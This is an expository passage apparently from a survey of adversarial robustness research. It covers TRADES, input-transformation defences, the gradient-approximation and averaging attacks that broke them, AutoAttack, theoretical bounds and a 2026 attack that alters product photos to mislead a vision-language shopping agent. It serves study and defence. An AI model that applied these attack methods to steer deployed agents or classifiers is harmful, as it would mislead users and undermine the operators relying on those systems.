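Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave the developer separate control over the gap. A network can fail on a picture under attack in two ways: it gets the original wrong, or it gets the original right and some altered version wrong. No picture can belong to both groups, so the shares add up:

R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

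R_rob is the error under attack and R_nat is the ordinary error. R_bdy, the boundary error, is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Since clean accuracy is 1 − R_nat and robust accuracy is 1 − R_rob, the boundary error equals the robustness gap. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues has a measured error under attack of 54.2%, the sum of 12.7% ordinary error and 41.5% boundary error.

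Reducing either the ordinary error or the boundary error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the class alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no ordinary error, but an attacker can always move the input into a neighbouring stripe, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an ordinary error of 50% and no boundary error, so it is more accurate under attack. But the attacker in this example changes the true class of the input, which the budget for pictures is supposed to prevent, so the example does not prove that the two errors must conflict on photographs.

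Neither error has a useful gradient, because both count mistakes. Zhang and colleagues replaced them with smooth losses and proved that the result bounds the error under attack, in the two-class case, as tightly as possible without assumptions about the data. Their method, TRADES, minimises the average of

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D( p(·|x), p(·|x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. In the second, D measures how much the network's probabilities change under attack, and β sets the weight of this term. Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ for β and use cross-entropy for D. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) for two lists of probabilities q and p and equals zero when they are identical.

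Suppose a network gives the true class a probability of 90% on the original picture and 60% under attack, and one other class gets the rest. Its ordinary loss is 0.11. With the attacked probabilities as q, the divergence is 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. At β = 6 the second term contributes 1.87, so nearly all of the total loss comes from the difference between the two predictions, even though the attack has not changed the predicted class.

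The second term compares the network's output under attack with its output on the original picture. It does not use the true class y, so a developer can compute it on pictures without labels, which became useful in later work. At δ = 0 the two outputs are the same, so D is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore change the attack to start from the original plus a little random noise.

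They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. They tested each one with 20 PGD steps:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78 points |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41 points |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33 points |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00 points |
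| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15 points |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08 points |

Raising β keeps narrowing the gap, but accuracy under attack improves less for each point of clean accuracy lost. Going from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2. Going from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 1.0, so about two thirds of that narrowing comes from lost clean accuracy. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, raising β over the same range reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the easier task.

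TRADES did better on a larger network, a WideResNet-34-10. With β = 6, it reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, which fell only to 56.43% with 1,000 steps. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.30% clean accuracy and scored 47.04% in the same 20-step test. TRADES therefore reduced the gap between clean and robust accuracy from 40.3 points to 28.3, and about four fifths of that reduction came from better accuracy under attack. With β = 1, TRADES scored slightly higher than the Mądry network on both measures. These results predate AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracies may well be lower.

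### The cost in computation

Bartoldson and colleagues counted the extra computation that adversarial training takes, in units of one forward pass through the network. An ordinary training iteration takes about 3 units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. An attack step takes only 2, because it needs the gradient with respect to the picture but not to the weights, so ten attack steps take 20 units.

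TRADES adds one forward pass to get the network's output on the unaltered picture, two more to compute the loss on both versions, and a backward pass through both, which takes 4 units. The total is 27 units, nine times the computation of an ordinary iteration. By the same count, Mądry and colleagues' seven-step training takes 14 units for the attack and 3 for the update, a little under six times the ordinary amount.

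Fixing a weak inner maximum by running a longer attack therefore takes a lot of computation. For every batch, each extra PGD step adds two thirds of the computation of an ordinary training iteration. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to choose between a stronger attack, a larger network and more training images.

### What the extra boundary costs

Adversarial training requires a network to correctly classify every point in a 3,072-dimensional box around each picture, whereas ordinary training requires this only for the picture itself. Each training step still corrects the network at only one point in the box. A common explanation for the loss of clean accuracy is that the decision boundary has to bend around these boxes, which puts some new pictures on the wrong side.

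If so, pictures near the boundary should matter most, but researchers have disagreed about how to train on them. Some methods give them more weight, while others give them less or attack them more gently. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They picked out the training pictures that the network classified correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could make it misclassify. During training, they then cut the attack budget for these pictures to that tenth or to zero.

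Reducing the changes to the boundary pictures had almost no effect on the network's robustness, though clean accuracy was better with some change than with none. Reducing the changes to the other pictures made the network much less robust. Wang and colleagues concluded that attacking the boundary pictures at full strength complicates the boundary without making the network more robust. They built a training method on this idea and report a better balance between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack than 14 earlier methods.

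The experiment suggests that some of the loss of clean accuracy is avoidable. It is weaker evidence about the gap, because robust accuracy barely changed. Wang and colleagues also blame a mismatch between changes in the picture and changes in the network's internal representation, but the experiment would have given the same result if full-strength attacks on these pictures were too hard to learn from.

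### Other budgets and other norms

Adversarial training only prepares a network for the changes used in training. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network lost accuracy sharply when the perturbation budget slightly exceeded the training value of 0.3, possibly because the network's thresholds were tuned to that value. On CIFAR-10, accuracy declined more smoothly.

A different norm can be a bigger problem. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) compares CIFAR-10 networks trained on different kinds of change, including changes with a limited ℓ1 norm. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all colour values, so a budget of 12 lets an attacker switch twelve values from 0 to 1. The figures come from many attacks on 1,000 test pictures, and the last column counts a picture only if the network withstood every attack.

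| Changes used in training | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.03 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| All three | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Training on ℓ∞ changes gave nearly as much protection against the ℓ2 attacks as training on ℓ2 changes did. This is plausible, because the ℓ∞ budget allows changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 1.66, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. But ℓ∞ training gave little protection against ℓ1 attacks, which can change a few values far more than the network saw in training. The network trained on ℓ1 changes held up reasonably well against ℓ1 PGD, but ℓ1 attacks that don't use gradients defeated it.

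Mądry and colleagues ran into the same problem on MNIST. They first reported that their ℓ∞-trained network also resisted large ℓ2 changes, because PGD rarely found an adversarial example even with an ℓ2 budget of 4.5. They withdrew this claim in a later version of the paper. The network's threshold filters had probably masked the gradients, and an attack that uses only the predicted class showed that the network was much less robust than PGD had suggested, though still more robust than an ordinary one. Training with PGD in one norm can therefore make a network look more robust in another norm than it is, as distillation did against gradient attacks in general.

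Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that it can be impossible for a classifier to be robust under two norms at once. In their example, the class y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with some probability above one half and −y otherwise. The d other features each have mean ηy and variance 1, where η shrinks as 1/√d. Together these d features can identify the class, although each is nearly useless alone.

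An ℓ∞ attacker who may change every feature by 2η can shift the average of each weak feature to that of the opposite class, but can barely change the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature and leave the others alone. An input of class +1 after the ℓ∞ attack therefore has the same distribution as an input of class −1 after the ℓ1 attack, with the strong feature pointing towards +1 and the weak ones towards −1. No classifier can tell the two apart, so any answer that is right under one attack is wrong under the other. A classifier's average error over the two attacks is thus at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

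The conflict is much less extreme for photographs. Tramèr and Boneh warn that results on such simple distributions may not carry over to real data. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training against several kinds of change usually lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points compared with training against each one separately. The last row of the table above shows an even smaller conflict. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* gets that result by training with an attack that tries a step in each norm at every iteration and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The resulting network was only 2.7 points worse against ℓ∞ attacks than the network trained on them alone, and better against the other two kinds.

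Training against several norms still leaves other attacks possible. Tramèr and Boneh also combined ℓ∞ noise with small image rotations and shifts, scaling each down so that together they used one budget. On networks trained against both kinds of change, the combination lowered accuracy more than applying only the more damaging of the two to each image.

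## 2017–2020: input transformations and the attacks that undid them

Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, and it mainly protects against the kind of change used in training. An alternative is to leave the classifier as it is and clean every picture before classifying it. The attacker has tuned thousands of tiny changes to work together on one network, so compressing the picture or shifting it slightly might spoil their effect without hiding what the picture shows.

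Early experiments supported this. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used Carlini and Wagner's attack to cut the accuracy of Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, to 2.6% on 500 pictures that it normally classifies correctly. Enlarging the attacked pictures from 330 to 331 pixels on each side raised accuracy to 97.8%. They suggested that attacks with many steps overfit to a specific network and input size. Enlargement helped less against a single-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 10 levels out of 255, raising accuracy only from 36.4% to 51.0%.

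### Compression, smoothing and quilting

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared five transformations on ImageNet. Two of them round numbers. Bit-depth reduction to 3 bits leaves each colour value with only eight possible levels. JPEG compression describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of 64 wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step Q. Suppose rounding moves a pattern's strength by r. An attacker's change d to that strength then disappears completely if

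|d| < Q/2 − |r|

With a step of 16, for example, a strength of 35 rounds to 32. If the attacker adds 4, the result is still 32. But if he adds 6, the strength becomes 41, which rounds to 48, so a change of 6 becomes a change of 16. Rounding therefore removes changes an attacker makes without accounting for it, but can enlarge those he aims at the thresholds.

A third transformation averages the classifier's predictions over 30 random crops, each enlarged to full size. The other two rebuild the picture. Total-variation minimisation discards about half of the pixels at random and looks for a smooth picture z that agrees with the rest:

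minimise ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

M is 1 for the pixels that remain and 0 for the others, and TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Image quilting rebuilds the whole picture from a library of a million 5-by-5 patches of clean photographs, choosing those that resemble the original patches, so none of the resulting pixels come from the attacker.

Guo and colleagues trained networks on transformed images and attacked them with perturbations whose ℓ2 norm was 6% of the image's. Across four attacks, accuracy was 41% to 50% with cropping, 31% to 48% with total-variation minimisation and 31% to 40% with quilting. A network trained on single-step adversarial examples scored 69% against the single-step attack but 2% to 22% against the other three, so transformations looked like the better defence against strong attacks.

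The defences also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50 to between 65% and 70% for the three defended networks. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) calls this loss the biggest obstacle for most defences of this kind. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that total-variation minimisation is also slow because it solves an optimisation problem for every picture.

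The more serious problem was that the attacker in these tests had access to the network but not the transformation. Guo and colleagues recognised that a defence is weak if the attacker can include it in the attack. They concluded that a strong transformation should be random and have no usable gradient, and left attacks designed for their own defences to future work.

### Random resizing and padding

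Xie and colleagues used randomness alone. Their defence enlarges a 299×299-pixel picture to a random size of up to 330×330 and places it at a random position inside a black 331×331 frame, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. The networks needed no retraining, and on clean pictures that they had classified correctly without the defence, it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points.

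Xie and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the layers. Preparing for one fixed combination had little effect, with Inception-v3 still scoring 97.4% against Carlini and Wagner's attack. When the attacker prepared for 21 combinations at once, accuracy fell to 62.9% against that attack and 32.8% against the single-step attack. An adversarially trained network with the random layers added scored at least 86.1% against every attack they tried. They did not test an attack on all the combinations, which they called "computationally impossible".

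The combined defence came second among 107 entries in a 2017 contest, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) also reports. It classified 92.4% of pictures correctly against 156 attacks, while adversarial training alone scored 77.3% and came 56th. The contest tested each defence against attacks that were not designed specifically for it, and random layers helped a great deal under those conditions.

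### Changing the code and redrawing the picture

Buckman, Roy, Raffel and Goodfellow designed thermometer encoding in response to the linearity argument. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the value then either does nothing or flips a digit, and the network no longer responds to it linearly. The developers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, and 80% when they added adversarial training, far more than any adversarially trained network had reached before.

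Two other defences used generative models, which learn what ordinary pictures look like. *PixelDefend* (2017) uses a model that estimates how probable a picture is. Its premise is that adversarial examples mostly have low probability, so it changes an incoming picture, within a limit, to make it more probable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists PixelDefend's claimed accuracy as 46% on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier.

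Defense-GAN uses a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture. To classify x, it searches for the z whose picture is closest to x and gives G(z) to the classifier:

answer = f(G(z*)), where z* minimises ‖G(z) − x‖

The search uses gradient descent from several starting points. If the generator can produce only realistic digits, its output G(z*) should not contain the adversarial change. The defense's developers tested it on MNIST, where Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled the most vulnerable version on 30% of digits and the strongest on less than 5%.

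### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network, without offering a proof. Seven of them turned out to depend on gradients that an attacker could not use, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called obfuscated gradients. They distinguished three kinds:

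- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong. Rounding is an example: its output stays constant for almost every small change of the input, so its gradient is zero.
- *Stochastic gradients* come from random defences. The attacker computes the gradient for one random draw, and the defence then makes another.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from defences that run a long loop before classifying. The gradient has to pass back through every round of the loop, and it shrinks towards zero or grows without limit.

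To deal with shattered gradients, the attacker can use an approximation. Write g for the transformation and f for the classifier. A useful transformation leaves the picture looking much the same, so g(x) is close to x, and the gradient of g is roughly that of a function that does nothing. The attacker therefore applies the real transformation when computing the network's answer and skips it when computing the gradient:

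∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

The resulting direction is slightly wrong, but over many steps it is usually good enough. Keeping the real transformation in the first half of the computation matters. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the approximation in both halves, the attack on PixelDefend did not work at all.

Against random defences, the attacker averages. The gradient of the expected output equals the expected gradient, so at each step he computes the gradient for k random draws t₁, …, tₖ and follows the mean:

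∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Suppose one gradient entry varies between draws and follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then has the right sign 54% of the time, and the mean of 40 draws has it 74% of the time. The attacker therefore doesn't have to go through all 12,528 combinations, because he only needs enough draws to estimate an average.

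When a defense runs a loop, the attacker can again use the approximation or search over a different variable. With Defense-GAN, he can search over the generator's input z for an image G(z) that is close to the original digit but misclassified. The gradient then passes through the generator only once.

### Claimed and re-tested accuracy

The table compares the published claims with the results that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner obtained within the same budgets or smaller ones.

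| Defence | Test and budget | Accuracy first claimed | Accuracy on re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Best transformation of Guo and colleagues | ImageNet, ℓ2 change of 1% of the picture's size | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, Inception-v3 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
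| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, ℓ2 of about 0.005 per pixel | 70% to over 95% | 55% |

Of the seven defences with obfuscated gradients, six failed completely and Defense-GAN failed partially. The six include a method that randomly switches off parts of the network and a detector of adversarial examples that its developers had not intended as a defence. The two remaining defences were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy under attack.

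In two of the results, adding an input transformation to adversarial training did not improve robustness. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training scored 30%, well below adversarial training alone. The developers had trained the network on examples from an attack that worked poorly on the encoded images, so the network never learned to withstand better attacks. PixelDefend added nothing to the robustness of an adversarially trained network.

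Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found digits that Defense-GAN's generator could produce and that still fooled the classifier. These needed changes about one and a half times as large as those that fooled an undefended network. Defense-GAN would fail on every such digit if it reproduced them exactly, but its search for the generator input z was imprecise and often changed the image enough for the classifier to get it right.

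Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also listed signs that an evaluator's gradients are unreliable. One is that a single-step attack works better than one with many steps, or that an attack made on another network works better than one with full access to the classifier. Another is that random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks fail. A third is that the success rate does not rise when the attacker may change the picture more, or that it stays below 100% even when the changes are unlimited. One of these signs was already present in the published results for thermometer encoding, where adversarial examples from a different network lowered accuracy to 67% but the attack with full access left it at 80%.

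### The adaptive tests of 2020

According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, developers tested hardly any defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. Yet when Tramèr, Carlini and their co-authors attacked thirteen defences they had chosen from leading conferences, all did worse than their developers had claimed. Most did no better than the undefended or ordinary adversarially trained network they were built on. The new attacks used only known techniques and were generally simpler than the developers' own.

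One of the thirteen, ME-Net, closely resembles total-variation minimisation. It deletes random pixels, fills them in by treating the picture as a matrix with a simple structure, and trains the classifier on the results. Its developers had approximated the gradient of the filling-in, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommended, but used only one random set of deleted pixels at each step of the attack. Averaging the gradient over 40 sets lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 35% to 15%. Accuracy for a version with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, whereas the same network scores above 40% with adversarial training alone.

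The remaining 15% accuracy was probably real robustness, but little of it came from the preprocessing. When Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues removed that step and attacked the classifier directly, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged images had apparently made the network itself slightly harder to fool.

Mixup inference, another of the thirteen, blends each picture with other pictures s before classification and averages the logits over 15 blends:

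x̃ = 0.6x + 0.4s

Blending shrinks the adversarial change to 60% of its size, but it shrinks the picture's content by the same factor. The developers tested this defense by averaging several separately made adversarial examples, and reported about 57% accuracy. An attack that averaged the gradients at every step reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The same adversarially trained network scored 42.5% without blending.

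Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences. They claimed that the developers had not shown the ideas behind these defences to be worthwhile, not that the ideas were worthless.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A careful re-test of every new defence takes a good deal of expert time, so researchers also wanted a fixed test that needed no tuning. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack for this purpose in 2020. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They begin with large steps, and when progress slows they halve the step and continue from the best point so far. One raises the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss whose basic form is

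DLR = −( Z_y − maxᵢ≠y Zᵢ ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ )

where Z_y is the true class's logit and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the flattened gradients that protected defensive distillation would not arise.

The third attack searches for the nearest point across the decision boundary, treating the boundary as locally flat. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares of the picture and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to a mistake. AutoAttack counts a picture as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

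AutoAttack is still not an adaptive attack. If a defence rounds its inputs, three of AutoAttack's four attacks have no useful gradient, which leaves only Square Attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues observe that score-based attacks like this one do badly against randomised defences, because a change in the score could come from either the attack's last step or a new random draw.

RobustBench therefore restricts which defences it admits. A network must generally have nonzero gradients with respect to the picture, it must give the same output every time for the same picture, and it must not run an optimisation loop before answering. Thermometer encoding breaks the first rule, random resizing the second and Defense-GAN the third. If an adaptive attack lowers a defence's robust accuracy, the leaderboard lists the lower figure. These rules make its scores more trustworthy, but they mean that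 the leaderboard mostly compares forms of adversarial training and provides little information about preprocessing.

### Why cleaning the input moves the problem

The combination h(x) = f(g(x)) takes a picture and returns a class, so it is a classifier with its own decision boundary. Its robust accuracy depends on the worst change to x for h, but the fragile changes in the early experiments were the worst changes for f. Their failure on h is hardly surprising, since an example made for one network often fails on another.

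A transformation could still help by moving the boundary further from ordinary pictures, but only if it gives nearly the same output for every version of a picture within the budget. A weak transformation, such as light compression, lets too much of the attack through, while a strong one removes the attack along with details that distinguish a wolf from a husky, which lowers clean accuracy. Räber, Aczel and colleagues describe this trade-off for image compression in *Keep It Real* (2025), where too little distortion leaves the adversarial noise in place and too much makes the picture unrecognisable.

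No setting of ordinary JPEG seems to offer a good compromise. When Räber and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on a ResNet-50 behind JPEG compression, it classified 5.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly at 4/255 and 0.24% at 8/255. With compression networks trained to produce realistic pictures, the figures were up to 39.0% and 21.2%. These networks replace discarded details with plausible ones, so they are closer to purification with generative models than to JPEG. The true figures may be lower, because the attacks mostly used only ten PGD steps. Even 39.0% is below the 46.7% that the defended ImageNet models on RobustBench average at 4/255 under the stronger AutoAttack.

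### Randomness, secrecy and the attacker's cost

Randomness increases the computation an attack needs, but usually by a modest factor. Averaging over 40 draws takes 40 times as many gradient computations, which inconveniences an evaluator testing many images but rarely stops an attacker who needs only one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a defence is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

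Randomness has drawbacks for the defender too. ME-Net sometimes misclassified unattacked pictures because it happened to delete an unlucky set of pixels. An attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly needs only one favourable draw. If the draws are independent, an adversarial example that works on 20% of them has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten tries.

Secrecy is a better argument in practice, since a real attacker may not know which transformation a system applies. But Guo and colleagues themselves cited Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Encryption can meet this standard because its secret is a key, and a nearly correct guess at the key is useless. With transformations, an attacker who merely suspects JPEG compression can prepare a change that survives a range of compression levels.

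Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, measured the effect of such a guess. They asked a vision-language model questions about 126 photographs containing writing, and attacked the photographs with a budget of 8/255. With JPEG compression at quality 20 as the defence, accuracy was 66.9% against a set of attacks that included one prepared for qualities from 60 to 95. Accuracy fell to 57.1% when they added an attack prepared for qualities down to 10. The second attacker knew the general type of defence but not its setting.

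### Web pages in 2026

In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues tested an online shopping agent. The agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, to choose the product a customer has asked for from five on a web page. The attacker alters the photograph of one wrong product to make the agent choose it. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 64/255, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. A person can see the change, but two annotators could still recognise the products.

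Lin and colleagues first used attacks prepared against the undefended model. With no defence in place, these attacks hit their target on 43 of 60 pages. They then let the attacker optimise through the defence for another 60 steps on each page, using the approximate gradient for JPEG and an average of two draws for random noise. The brackets in the table give 95% intervals.

| Defence | Loss of clean accuracy | Accuracy, attacker unaware of the defence | Accuracy, adaptive attacker |
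|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% [28.3, 51.7] | 8.3% [1.7, 16.7] |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 16/255 | 3.4 points | 39.6% [28.3, 51.3] | 12.1% [5.0, 20.0] |

With 60 pages the intervals are wide, but they do not overlap for either defence. The adaptive score counts the worst of three altered photographs, including the one from the first test, so it cannot be higher than the first score. Some of the drop may therefore come from the extra attempts and optimisation rather than knowledge of the defence.

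Stronger compression helped against an attacker unaware of the defence. JPEG at quality 10 kept accuracy at 68.3%, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by 7.5 points. Lin and colleagues also cite an earlier study of attacks on Qwen3-VL, in which JPEG at quality 75 cut the attacker's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, but an attacker who optimised through the compression raised it back to 53.3%. In their own adaptive test, four of the five diffusion-based purifiers kept between 30% and 81% accuracy, more than JPEG or noise, while the fifth fell to 10%. The 30% and 10% figures come from only 20 pages.

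## 2018–2020: proofs that some gap is unavoidable, and their limits

After many defences had been broken, some researchers began in 2018 to study mathematically whether a classifier could be both accurate and robust. One group of proofs relies on the geometry of high-dimensional space, where a small region of errors can lie close to almost every input. Another group shows that the most accurate classifier and the most robust one may have to use different features of the data. All of these proofs make assumptions about the data, so how much they explain depends on whether photographs meet them.

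### The concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, invented a problem simple enough to analyse completely. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in n dimensions, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. The inner sphere has radius 1 and the outer one 1.3. A rule that compares the point's distance from the centre with 1.15 classifies every point correctly, and stays correct after any change with an ℓ2 size below 0.15.

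Gilmer and colleagues set n to 500 and trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. It made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They attacked it with a version of PGD that returns the point to its own sphere after every step, so the true class can't change. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. When n was below 100, they found no errors, though some may have existed.

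PixelDefend and Defense-GAN assumed that adversarial examples lie away from ordinary inputs. This is false on the spheres, where every altered point could have appeared in the data.

A simpler network in the same paper shows how a classifier can be so accurate and still have errors nearby. It answers "outer" when

Σᵢ αᵢ zᵢ² > 1

where z is the input after a rotation and the αᵢ are 500 learned coefficients. The network is perfect only if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. At a random point on the inner sphere, each zᵢ² is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average coefficient, and coefficients that are too high cancel out against lower ones. But an attacker can move the point towards an axis whose coefficient is above 1. On the axis itself the sum equals that one coefficient, and the network is wrong. After training on a million points, more than half of the coefficients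 were outside the correct range, yet the estimated error rate was below one in ten billion.

### Why the errors are close

Gilmer and colleagues proved a bound that applies to any classifier on this problem. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance d from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

d ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a share μ of a normal distribution lies. For example, it is 2.33 when μ is 1%.

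The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which sets of a given size have the smallest neighborhoods. It shows that, for a given error rate μ, the errors are furthest from the other points on average when they form a cap around one pole. On a high-dimensional sphere, however, nearly all points are close to the equator, whichever pole is chosen. Each coordinate of a random point roughly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, or 0.045 for n = 500. A cap containing 1% of the points must therefore extend down to 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.10, above the equator, which is close to a typical point.

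To double that distance, a developer would have to cut the error rate from 1% to about 1.6 in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained three network designs on five amounts of data. The distances they measured were all close to the bound, so the networks were about as robust on this problem as their error rates allowed.

Robustness is still possible under the bound, since a classifier with no errors has no adversarial examples on the spheres either. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a near-perfect robust solution that links any two points closer together than a threshold slightly above √2. Random points are about 1.41 apart on the inner sphere, 1.84 apart on the outer sphere, and 1.64 apart when one is on each. A new inner point therefore links to the other inner points, a new outer point links to nothing, and a small change to either point doesn't alter its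 links. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) shows how to convert an accurate classifier for the spheres into a provably robust one, though it withstands somewhat smaller changes than the optimal classifier would.

### From spheres to other data

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every distribution with concentration of measure, which means that most points are close to any set containing at least half of the probability. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a region that contains 1% of such data. Expanding that region by a small distance makes it cover half of the data, and expanding it by another small distance makes it cover nearly all. An attacker can therefore move almost any input into the original region with a small change.

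For example, if an input is made of n independent parts, the attacker needs to change only on the order of √n of them, a share that shrinks as n grows. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that such attacks can run in polynomial time, so the defender can't rely on the errors being too hard to find. But the pixels of a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether the space of images is concentrated.

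Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replaced the assumption about errors with one about how widely each class spreads. Their inputs fill a cube in which every colour value runs from 0 to 1. Let U be the highest probability density of a class, which is 1 if its pictures are spread evenly over the whole cube and larger if they cluster. For any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, a random picture is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different answer with probability at least

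1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, U is 2. With ε = 0.5, a common ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, the formula gives 87%, however accurate the classifier is. The formula doesn't depend on the number of pixels, although the cube's diagonal grows as √n and is 55 for CIFAR-10-sized images.

The guarantee depends heavily on U, though. Suppose the pictures of a class are spread evenly over half the range of each of their 3,072 colour values. U is then 2³⁰⁷², and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18.4, or four fifths of the distance between two random points in the cube. Even if the pictures cover 90% of each range, ε has to be about 7, fourteen times the usual budget. Photographs are much more clustered than that, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

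For the ℓ∞ norm, which most researchers use, the result is weaker still. At 8/255 the formula gives a negative probability even when U is 1. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the formula can't be improved much, because some sets in the cube expand almost as slowly in the ℓ∞ norm as it allows.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether more pixels alone make classification less robust. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, and proved that making a digit b times larger on each side multiplies the ℓ2 distance at which vulnerability is unavoidable by exactly b. The digit's ℓ2 size grows by the same factor, so that distance stays the same relative to the digit. This agrees with Tanay and Griffin's earlier experiment on enlarged digits. Ordinary networks became easier to fool on the larger digits, but Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the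 training, because adversarially trained networks followed the predicted scaling.

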